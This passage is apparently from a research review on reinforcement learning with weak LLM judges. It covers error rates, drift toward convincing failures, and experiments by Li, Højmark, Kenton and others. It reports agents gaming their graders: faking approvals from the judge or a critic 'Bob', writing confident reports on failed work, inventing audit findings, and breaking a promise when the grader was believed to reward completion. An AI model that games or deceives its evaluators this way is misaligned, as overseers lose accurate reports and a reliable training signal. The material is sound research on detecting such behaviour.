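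*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to this line of evidence because the checkers used in practice are usually deterministic. A rule that misreads a particular fraction misreads it every time, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem again, so mistakes in one pass could cancel those in another. The paper's experiments used wrong reference answers that a model had produced. According to *Checking the Checkers*, these answers lowered accuracy, averaged over five maths tests, by 1.5 points when they made up a tenth of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Known methods of correcting for random noise did not recover the lost accuracy.

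The results on tolerance suggest that a fairly capable model can learn from a judge whose errors are random, even when J is well below 1. None of these experiments trained an agent that works through many steps. Slower learning would be a bigger problem for such an agent, since every extra attempt may involve dozens of actions on a live website.

### Recognizing success can be easier than achieving it

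A J slightly above zero is enough in theory but would make training very slow. To be useful on tasks it can't do itself, a judge has to recognize success much more reliably than it can achieve it, which is easy on some agent tasks.

A judge can easily check whether an agent booked a table, because the confirmation page shows all the relevant details in one place. It is also easy to check whether the agent changed an account setting or added a particular product to a cart, because the site displays the result.

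Other web tasks leave no such evidence. If the user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon in May, the final page shows a flight and a price but not whether a cheaper one exists. To find out, the judge would have to repeat the search, so its ability to do the task limits its ability to judge it.

Large code changes can be even harder to judge. Suppose an agent edits forty files to add a billing feature, and one function now charges customers twice if their subscription renews on the day the clocks change. The feature works when tried, and the existing tests pass. To notice the defect, a judge has to understand how the function interacts with the rest of the program, perhaps better than the agent that wrote it. A judge that can't do this will accept the flawed patch about as often as a sound one, so its J for defects like this is close to zero.

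The Qwen team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that for coding agents, producing a plausible solution is now easier than verifying it reliably, a reversal of the traditional relationship. One reason is that models and the software around them have become good at generating complex candidates. Another is that a test suite or a judge can only approximate what the user wants, and users often can't state their expectations fully until they see a solution that violates them. Training then widens the gap between that approximation and what the user wants. Even deciding whether a task's tests match its description is difficult. The team's best judge for this could explore the repository and see the reference solution, yet human labelers found about a quarter of the tasks it passed to be misaligned.

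Even if the Qwen team are right, an agent could still learn from a weaker judge. The derivation requires only that the judge accept good patches more often than bad ones, and a judge could do that while being worse at verifying patches than the agent is at writing them. But J is likely to fall as the agent improves and its remaining mistakes become harder to catch. To counter this, the team propose to keep improving the verifier along with the agent.

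### Sharpening and new ability

Reinforcement can also take an agent past its judge without teaching it new abilities. Suppose an agent books the right table in one attempt out of five. Its successes get higher advantages on average than its failures, so they become more common, until it succeeds in four attempts out of five. Its best bookings are no better than they were before training. Researchers call this sharpening, because the agent concentrates its probability on behaviour it already sometimes produced.

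The usual way to tell sharpening from new ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent with a 20% success rate on every task has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k, the agent has become more consistent but can't solve a wider range of tasks. In one of Plesner and colleagues' noisy runs, with 40% of groups flipped, pass@1 ended at 75.6%, about 6 points below the clean run, while pass@16 matched the clean run's. The noise reduced consistency but not the range of problems the model could solve. To separate sharpening from new ability, Wang instead compared randomly sampled answers with the models' most probable ones. In two runs, accuracy on the sampled answers rose by 0.13 and 0.23, while accuracy on the most probable answers barely changed.

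Sharpening, which makes an agent more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes solve, can be enough for it to surpass its judge. Suppose the judge would solve 50% of a set of tasks if it attempted them itself, while the agent solves 40% on a single attempt but 90% at least once in ten attempts. If training made the agent solve that 90% consistently, it would far outperform the judge. This kind of gain is limited by what the agent can already sometimes do, and the judge only has to help identify the agent's better attempts.

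In the theory of Rad and colleagues, reinforcement can only sharpen an agent's existing behavior. A solution that the agent never produces never receives a reward, so a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Their model also predicts that if an agent knows several correct ways to complete a task, the one it used most at the start gains probability fastest and eventually displaces the others.

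For agents that take many steps, sharpening is harder to distinguish from new ability. An agent that gets each of 30 steps right 80% of the time completes the whole task about once in 800 attempts, assuming the steps are independent and it can't recover from a mistake. If it learns to get each step right 98% of the time, it completes the task 55% of the time. Technically this is sharpening, but a user would see an agent doing something it previously couldn't.

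A weak judge is unlikely to produce that change by grading the 30-step task alone. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, only about one in 300 attempts it accepted would be a real success. J is still 0.5, but the squared factor in the learning equation makes progress extremely slow. The agent would have to improve its individual steps on shorter tasks, where it succeeds often enough for the judge's verdicts to be informative.

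Sharpening also makes it harder to tell how much an agent has learned from its judge. Lv and colleagues rewarded their model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. It reached 70.2% on the same maths test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards, before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer. They argue that the model had learned to reason in pretraining and that the reward only brought out this ability.

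*Checking the Checkers* describes an even stranger case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on this test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model saw the test during pretraining, because it could complete 54.6% of the questions when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. Lv and colleagues used the same test and a closely related model, so part of the apparent tolerance for noise in their results may not come from learning from verdicts. Attributing an agent's improvement to a weak judge requires a comparison run with random rewards, and preferably a test newer than the model.

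### The assumption about the judge's errors

The derivation treats TPR and FPR as constants. This doesn't require the judge to flip a coin, only that its errors have nothing to do with anything the agent can control. If some screenshots fail to load at random and the judge guesses in those cases, the agent can't change how often that happens. If the judge is more likely to accept a failed booking when the final message sounds confident, the agent can change its messages. The gradient then has two more terms:

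∇q = J ∇p + p ∇TPR + (1 − p) ∇FPR

The last term rewards the agent for making its failures more acceptable to the judge. It is largest when the agent fails often, and it can outweigh the first term even if J is high. Egashira and colleagues call errors systematic, rather than random, when they depend on the task or the output.

Plesner and colleagues ran a small comparison with real judges, replacing the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. The researchers did only one run per judge and don't claim to have identified what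 the model was exploiting, but random errors would not produce this pattern.

In the worked example, the agent succeeds 40% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. If it wrote its final messages in a way that raised the judge's FPR from 0.3 to 0.9, its average reward would rise to 0.86 without it completing any more tasks. That is more than the 0.8 it would earn by completing every task correctly.

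## How does an agent come to learn its judge's mistakes?

An agent can learn its judge's mistakes without knowing that it has a judge. It only has to occasionally produce, by accident, a kind of failed attempt that the judge tends to accept. Training makes that kind of attempt more common, just as it does with real successes, and in the long run whichever kind the judge accepts more often becomes the most common.

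### Three kinds of trajectory

Suppose an agent's trajectories on a booking task fall into three kinds. Correct ones book the right table, plainly wrong ones never reach a confirmation page, and convincingly wrong ones end with a confirmation page and a tidy report but book the wrong day.

| Kind of trajectory | Share at the start | Chance that the judge accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 80% |
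| Plainly wrong | 58% | 10% |
| Convincingly wrong | 2% | 95% |

This judge is good by the usual measures. Its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR, averaged over both kinds of failure, is 0.13. Its J is therefore 0.67, as high as that of the best judging procedure Rosset and colleagues tested. A trainer who checked the judge on 100 of the agent's trajectories would see about two convincing failures and might attribute them to chance.

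With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best possible policy has a simple form. It multiplies the starting share of each kind of trajectory by exp(k r), where r is the chance of acceptance and k = 1/β, and then rescales so that the shares add up to one:

new share = starting share · exp(k r) / Σ [starting share · exp(k r)]

k measures how strongly training optimizes for the judge's verdicts. Idealized training without a penalty passes through the same series of policies, with k growing in proportion to training time, so the table below also describes the course of one long run of such training.

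| k | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 87% | 2% | 11% | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.88 | −0.15 |
| 40 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.94 | −0.15 |

True success more than doubles and then collapses, while the judged reward rises throughout. Plain mistakes make up more than half of the agent's trajectories at first. Early on, the agent mostly stops making them, and nearly all of their share goes to correct trajectories, which start out twenty times as common as convincing failures. But the ratio of convincing failures to correct trajectories doubles every time k rises by 4.6. By k = 6, hardly any plain mistakes are left, so convincing failures can grow only at the expense of correct trajectories.

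The turning point follows from the formula. The share of any kind of trajectory grows, in proportion to its size, at the rate

r − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward. Correct trajectories gain ground as long as the average reward is below their own acceptance rate of 0.80, and lose ground afterwards. J reaches zero at exactly the same point, because the remaining failures are by then as acceptable to the judge as the successes. J fell from 0.67 to below zero because the agent stopped making the mistakes that the judge could catch.

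The average reward can't fall in this model, because its growth rate equals the variance of r across the agent's trajectories, which is never negative. When the judge's errors are uniform, the average reward also can't exceed the judge's TPR. So if it rises above the TPR measured at the start, either the agent has found something the judge rewards more than ordinary correct work, or its correct work has become easier for the judge to recognize.

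If the judge would solve 60% of such tasks itself, the agent does better than the judge when k is between about 1.2 and 17, and worse outside that range.

### Which numbers matter

Convincing failures become as common as correct work at

k = ln(share correct / share convincing) / (r convincing − r correct)

with the shares taken at the start. Changing one number at a time gives very different futures for the same agent.

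| Change to the example | Peak true success | k at which convincing failures catch up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 20 |
| They start at 0.2% instead of 2% | 98% | 35 |
| The judge accepts 85% of them instead of 95% | 93% | 60 |
| The judge accepts 75% of them | Keeps rising | Never |
| The judge accepts 96% of correct work instead of 80% | Keeps rising | Never |

Making the mistake ten times rarer at the start delays the collapse less than one might hope, because the starting share affects the timing only through its logarithm. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for convincing failures and correct work matters more, and its sign determines whether the agent drifts at all. Even when the judge accepts three quarters of the convincing failures, the agent ends up doing correct work, because the judge accepts correct work slightly more often. The last row shows that a judge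 can also prevent drift by accepting more of the real successes, without rejecting any more failures.

An agent in real training may learn its judge's mistakes more slowly or more quickly than the formula predicts. In the formula, even the rarest behaviour grows smoothly, but a trainer who samples five attempts per task will at first see a convincing failure in only about one group in ten, and a kind of failure that is never sampled can't be reinforced. On the other hand, a language model that learns to write a reassuring report on one task will probably write one on other tasks too. The example also holds the acceptance rates and the list of possible failures constant, but both may change as the agent becomes more capable.

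### The rise and fall in earlier experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this pattern in chatbot replies before language models were commonly trained as agents, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences to label pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

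As the chatbot moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, a two-parameter curve fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting chatbot. The coefficient a describes how useful the proxy is at first, and b how quickly its errors catch up. Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines, so a stronger judge helped, at least when all the judges learned from the same source.

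A KL penalty did not improve the gold score that the chatbot could reach at a given distance, and worked much like stopping training earlier. The same is true in the three-kinds example, where a penalty determines which row of the table the agent ends up in but doesn't change the rows.

Their result on chatbot size fits less well with the usual worry about weak judges. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started with a better score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but it did not exploit the proxy more. Its gold score peaked at a similar distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

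Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found nearly the opposite in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated environments, including traffic control and a video game, on nine proxy rewards that deviated from the true objective. They varied the agents' network size, training time, action precision and observation quality. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the proxy reward was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. Smaller networks let the cars merge onto the motorway, but networks past a certain size kept them waiting on the ramp so that the motorway traffic moved fast.

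The two findings may be compatible. In the formula above, the agent's ability affects the result only through the kinds of trajectory it produces and how acceptable they are. Two chatbots of different sizes that make roughly the same kinds of flawed replies should drift at roughly the same rate. If a larger network can carry out a manoeuvre that a smaller one can't, its table of trajectories has an extra row, and the network will move toward that manoeuvre if it earns a higher reward than honest work. So the agent's size should matter mainly when it makes new kinds of failure possible or old ones more convincing.

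### Do better agents fail more convincingly?

Researchers can check that last possibility without training anything, by giving one fixed judge the failures of weaker and stronger agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) did this with 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that people have run with many models and settings. All 35 submissions attempted the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems where patches are checked with each project's own tests. The weakest submission solved 20.0% of the issues by those tests, and the strongest solved 77.6%.

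Three language models then judged each patch. They received the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the agent's trajectory.

| Judge | Median FPR | Range of FPR across agents | Median share of working patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

As a judge, GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's, with the same prompt and the same issues. Some of this gap could arise because strong agents fail only on the hard issues. To remove that effect, Li compared each agent's failures with other agents' failures on the same issue, and did the same for successes.

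The pattern still held, with an average rank correlation across the judges of +0.82 between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failed patches (+1 would mean identical rankings). The judges accepted failures from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures from the worse half. They also recognized the better agents' successes more often, but this effect was smaller, so J fell as the agents improved, with a correlation of −0.75.

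A follow-up tested eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 issues. The correlations were +0.944 for false acceptance and −0.937 for J. If success rates were unrelated to false acceptance, a correlation that strong would occur in about one in 10,000 random orderings of the eight configurations. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to mini-SWE-agent, but because the follow-up reused the same issues, it provides little evidence about other tasks.

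A project's tests sometimes reject a patch that works. If that happened mostly to strong agents, the judges would look worse than they are. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, compare a sample of the failed patches that most judges had accepted with the maintainers' own fixes. It disagreed with the test result for 23% of them, so the FPRs in the table are probably somewhat too high. But it disagreed no more often for strong agents than for weak ones, so the trend holds unless GPT-5.5 misses the same errors as the judges.

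Web agents show a weaker version of the same effect. Li reanalysed 1,106 trajectories from AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues' expert-labelled collection, and the verdicts of 15 automatic evaluators. All 15 accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful of the four agents, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. They all accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the least successful agent, less often, by 6.7 points. With only four agents, a pattern this strong could easily arise by chance, so it does not establish a trend with ability.

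In the three-kinds example, a better agent seems to shift from plain failures to convincing ones, or to make its convincing failures more acceptable to the judge, before anyone has trained it against that judge. A trainer who starts with a stronger agent may therefore have less room for real improvement before drift begins.

Li trained no agent, however, and the comparison is observational. The submissions differ in model family, release date and budget as well as ability, and any of these might affect how a patch looks to a judge. The agents also hadn't learned from these judges' verdicts. Training against a judge would add the selection shown in the example to any effect of ability alone, and this study can't measure how much it would add.

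Training did produce convincing failures in Rosu and Wang (2026), *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours and gave each investigation a reward. Under the first two rewards they tried, the agent learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. Results improved when a judge compared pairs of investigations.

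### What makes a failure convincing

Judges accepted more failures on easier tasks in AgentRewardBench, but fewer on easier tasks for the coding agents. In AgentRewardBench, the language-model judges accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23 to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. This seemed to support the idea that convincing failures are near misses, since an agent that fails a task others can solve has probably come close, and the judge overlooks the small remaining error. Li therefore predicted the same pattern for the coding agents before looking at their verdicts, but found the opposite. False acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that all other agents solved than on issues that none of them solved, depending on the judge. Perhaps a mistake in an easy patch is easier to see.

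Another guess is that confident language persuades the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that identify the customer, narrate a plan and end with a polished confirmation even though the booking has failed. In the paper's test, a judge with generic instructions accepted 17.3% of failed customer-service trajectories, and one with criteria derived from labelled examples accepted 11.5%. The difference is only three trajectories, so it is weak evidence that better criteria help.

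Li ran a randomized experiment on how an agent's final message affects its judges. The three judges saw some patches alone, some with the agent's final message, and some with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the matching message changed the judges' false acceptance rates by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, none distinguishable from zero. This doesn't rule out persuasion in general, because these judges could read the patch themselves, unlike a web judge without screenshots, and nobody had trained the agents to write persuasive messages.

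The clearest explanation came from a third benchmark, τ-bench, where agents act as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop, and succeed or fail according to the final state of a database. Li compared two agents on 155 tasks. Three of the four judges accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. The fourth judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly favored GPT-4o instead. In the shop tasks, it rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse.

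GPT-6 Sol's written reasons suggest that it rejected some of Claude's successful conversations because Claude broke a rule in the shop's policy, which forbids an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful shop conversation, and GPT-4o broke it 0.5 times. The database check doesn't cover the rule, but the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successes and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

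An agent trained against that judge could raise its reward considerably by dropping the habit, without serving any more customers correctly. Whether this counts as learning the judge's mistake depends on what the trainer wanted. If the rule matters, the database check is wrong, not the judge. A judge can only be mistaken relative to some definition of success, and here the judge and the database check unintentionally used different definitions.

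### Why old measurements of the judge don't help

A trainer who knows that a judge makes errors might measure them once and correct for them afterwards. Since the average verdict q equals FPR + J p, the true success rate is

p = (q − FPR) / J

Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect medical tests. It works if the error rates stay the same. If the trainer measures them on an old version of the agent and they have changed by ΔTPR and ΔFPR for the new one, the estimate of p is off by

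(ΔTPR · p + ΔFPR · (1 − p)) / J_old

Suppose the judge had a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.55 on the old version, which succeeded 55% of the time. The new version succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 87% of its successes and 65% of its failures. The judge's raw acceptance rate rises from 71.5% to 78.2%, an apparent gain of 6.7 points when the real gain is 5. If this rate is corrected with the old error rates, the new version appears to succeed 77% of the time, an apparent gain of 22 points. The correction divides by a J of 0.30, which more than triples the effect of a modest change in the judge's errors.

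Li tried the correction on 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions with each of the three judges. It made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse, and the average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of the increase comes from sampling noise, which dividing by J also magnifies. In simulations where the judge's errors didn't depend on the agent, correction multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. On AgentRewardBench, where the judges were better, the error rose only from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

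Without correction, the verdicts were less misleading but still too confident. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically clear improvement that the tests could not confirm. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran with higher reasoning effort and changed surrounding software, its success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges.

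These comparisons resemble a trainer's comparison of two checkpoints from one run. If the judge's false positive rate has risen between them, its verdicts will overstate the progress, and using error rates measured on the earlier checkpoint may make the estimate worse. Li recommends auditing both checkpoints by establishing the ground truth on a random sample of tasks.

The judge can save a little of that work. With 80 tasks labelled for both versions, adding the judge's verdicts on all the other tasks narrowed the margin of error by about 5% on SWE-bench and 13% on AgentRewardBench. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so only the few tasks where they differ help show which version is better, and the judges were least reliable on those tasks. In Li's planning example, detecting a 5-point improvement that would carry over to new tasks takes about 780 labelled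 tasks without a judge and about 610 with one.

### Stumbling on errors or aiming at the grader

In the three-kinds example, the agent does not know what its judge accepts. It books the wrong day by accident, and training reinforces the mistake. A capable language model might instead learn to work out what the grader will reward and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is the exploiting behaviour itself. For example, a model can learn one narrow trick for passing tests without having any notion of a grader.

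When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well with the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do the task well. Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes its reasons down. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match.

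In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave. Both copies then wrote code from prompts that did not mention the preferences. If each copy writes in its grader's preferred style, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

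The swap matters because a model told only about the grader's preferences might act as though users shared them. To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for all three models on short Python tasks, but failed for the user-pleasing model on three other sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this failure to that model having learned its role poorly.

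They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. The increase was strong on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the models' choices changed little.

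A separate experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
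|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it had seen any documents, so the 9% is the striking result. Believing that honesty earned reward was enough to make the model keep its promise. A developer who tested only the copy with this belief might have concluded that it was honest.

Later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing documents or at remembering them during longer reasoning. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found none that accounted for the results. But the study covered only one training run of one model, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, not a weak model reading trajectories. The study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes earns reward, but not how often such a model goes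 on to find real errors in a judge.

Learning to exploit rewards seems to strengthen the tendency. Researchers had separately trained versions of two open models to cheat on coding tasks. In the coding-style test, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. An agent that first finds its judge's errors by chance may therefore become more inclined to look for them, though the evidence comes from only two models.

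### When training might favour aiming

Explanations of why reinforcement should produce a general interest in the grader, and not just a collection of tricks, are still mostly theoretical. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to describe quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test competing explanations of why misaligned traits spread.

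Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and that enough diversity can compensate for a low initial probability of it.

The three-kinds example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a trainer takes the optimization that would bring k to 20 on one type of task and spreads it over ten types, so that k reaches only 2 on each. Suppose also that the judge makes a different mistake on each type. The ratio of a trick that works on only one type to correct work then grows by a factor of exp(0.15 × 2), or about 1.35. If a general habit of working out what the judge will accept earned the same advantage on every type, its ratio to correct work would grow by a factor of exp(0.15 × 20), or about 20. The amount of variety matters because the general habit is probably much rarer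 at the start and takes some reasoning each time.

Other motives could spread in the same way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour about equally. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because developers can make well-intentioned behaviour earn nearly as much reward.

How much a low starting share in the example protects a trainer with a weak judge depends on how the agent finds the judge's mistakes. An agent that finds them only by chance can't exploit a mistake it never triggers, and a rarely triggered exploit takes a long time to spread. An agent that aims at the grader can work out from the task and past rewards what the judge is unlikely to check, and deliberately try it. A low starting share then delays the exploit only a little, and protection depends on whether the judge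 accepts the result more readily than correct work.

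## Where the right answers are known, do trained models pass their judges?

To find out whether a judge accepts some mistakes more readily than correct work, an experimenter has to train a model against it and check the model's work by other means. The checking is easy with competition mathematics problems because each has one correct final answer. A program can grade everything the model produces during training, while the reward comes only from a judge that is not given the correct answers.

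In these experiments, the judge evaluates a single solution rather than a trajectory. The agent writes one solution to one problem, without a browser, tools or any feedback along the way. The judge can therefore make mistakes about whether the mathematics is right, but the experiments don't cover mistakes about what happened on a website.

### A Gemini model trained by a smaller one

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most informative of these experiments. Their agent was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and their frozen judge was the smaller, less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took problems from a private collection that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using half for training and holding back half for validation.

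The agent reasons in private and then writes a visible solution. The judge reads the problem and the visible solution, thinks step by step, and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and the reward is the share of votes in the agent's favour. The study was mainly about debate, in which a critic attacks the solution before the judge votes, but the runs without a critic test what an agent can learn from a weaker judge alone.

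| | Accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Agent before training | Slightly below the judge |
| Agent's peak with the judge's reward | 72.6% |
| Agent's peak with a verifiable reward | 77.3% |

The agent passed its judge by about 6 points, and since it started behind, the lead came from training. Taking the judge's own score as the lower reference and the peak with verifiable rewards as the upper one, the performance gap recovered is

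(72.6 − 66.7) / (77.3 − 66.7) = 0.56

The paper's headline figure of 45% is a different quantity, namely the share of the distance from 72.6% to 77.3% that debate closed.

How impressive the agent's 6-point lead is depends on what counts as the judge's ability. The judge's 66.7% comes from one attempt per problem. That is a fair comparison with the agent's accuracy, which also counts single attempts, but the judge votes eight times when it grades. If it also solved each problem eight times and gave its most common answer, it would probably score higher, and the agent's lead would shrink. The judge, Flash Lite, also had not been trained on these problems, and training might have raised its score.

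The 72.6% is also a peak, which the researchers found by checking accuracy against the answer key throughout three runs. Choosing the best point inflates the figure a little. The 77.3% is inflated in the same way, but it comes from a single run.

A variation on the experiment gives further evidence that the judge's reward carried real information. The researchers told the agent to give a wrong final answer and persuade the judge that it was right. Accuracy started much lower but rose during training to about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was the easier way to win the judge's votes, so the agent learned to ignore its instructions.

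### What the agent learned after its peak

After the peak, accuracy declined while the judge's reward kept rising, as in the three-kinds example. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The agent's higher success rate doesn't fully explain this drop. For example, with a judge whose TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.4, raising the agent's success rate from 65% to 72.6% would lower the correlation only from 0.53 to 0.52. Once accuracy starts to fall, the same effect should raise the correlation again. The judge's error rates must therefore have changed, even though the judge stayed the same.

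The agent began to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also impersonated the judge, or a critic called Bob, approving of the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%.

One problem concerned a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunchtime letter 8 has been typed. In how many different orders might the secretary type whatever remains? The agent reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could still be in the pile, and that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and go first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter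 9, so the correct count is

Σ C(7, k) · (k + 2) = 704

The agent's solution included the words "Easy win" and invented comments in which Bob could find no flaws and the judge found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the agent's argument step by step and accepted 128 as the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

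The agent's prompt described a judge it had to convince, who might be less capable than the agent, and an opponent named Bob who would look for errors. This probably explains why Bob appears in the solutions even when no critic took part, and it may have made the hacks more blatant than they would be in an agent given no information about its grader. However, the judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language, and the hacks still fooled it.

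Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The agent hacked this judge sooner, using similar tricks, such as announcing "The judge is convinced". The judge was the same model in both cases, so reducing its reasoning was enough to make the decline start sooner.

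When trained with verifiable rewards, the agent overfit in the ordinary way, earning considerably more reward on its training problems than on validation problems. Less expectedly, this gap was much smaller with the judge's reward, and the difference between the two kinds of training grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics, because a trick that convinces the judge on one problem tends to work on the next, whereas a method for solving a counting problem doesn't help with geometry.

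This removes a common safeguard for trainers without ground truth. Machine-learning researchers usually hold back some tasks and become suspicious if the reward on them lags behind the reward in training, but an agent that is learning to hack its judge can easily pass that check. Kenton and colleagues also warn that a few problems on which the judge is easy to deceive might affect the agent's behaviour on all the others.

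Kenton and colleagues write in their summary of the work that a single model trained directly on the judge's reward learned to hack it in every setup they tried.

### A judge that scored 42% on the exam

An earlier experiment had a better outcome. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to solve integrals. The agent was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. Before training, the agent scored 50% on the exam, while its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 42%. After training on the judge's verdicts, the agent averaged 67% and was still improving when the researchers ended the run because of the cost of calling GPT-4o.

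The judge played no part in scoring the 67%. During training, a program tracked accuracy by checking answers written in the notation of SymPy, a mathematics library. For the final results, the researchers checked the answers by hand, because the program marked answers wrong for formatting mistakes, which the untrained model often made. Otherwise, part of the measured improvement might have come from better formatting.

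The judge received the problem and the agent's answer, without the agent's working, and replied "correct" or "incorrect". The paper discusses judges that execute code to make checking easier, but the setup it describes for this experiment doesn't include code execution.

GPT-4o may not have needed one, because many integrals are much easier to check than to solve. Finding the integral of x·eˣ takes a technique called integration by parts. To check the answer (x − 1)·eˣ, one differentiates it:

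eˣ + (x − 1)·eˣ = x·eˣ

A model can apply the fixed rules of differentiation even if it would never have found the answer itself. No such rules can check an answer of 128 to the problem about letters, so a judge has to count the orders itself or find the gap in the agent's argument.

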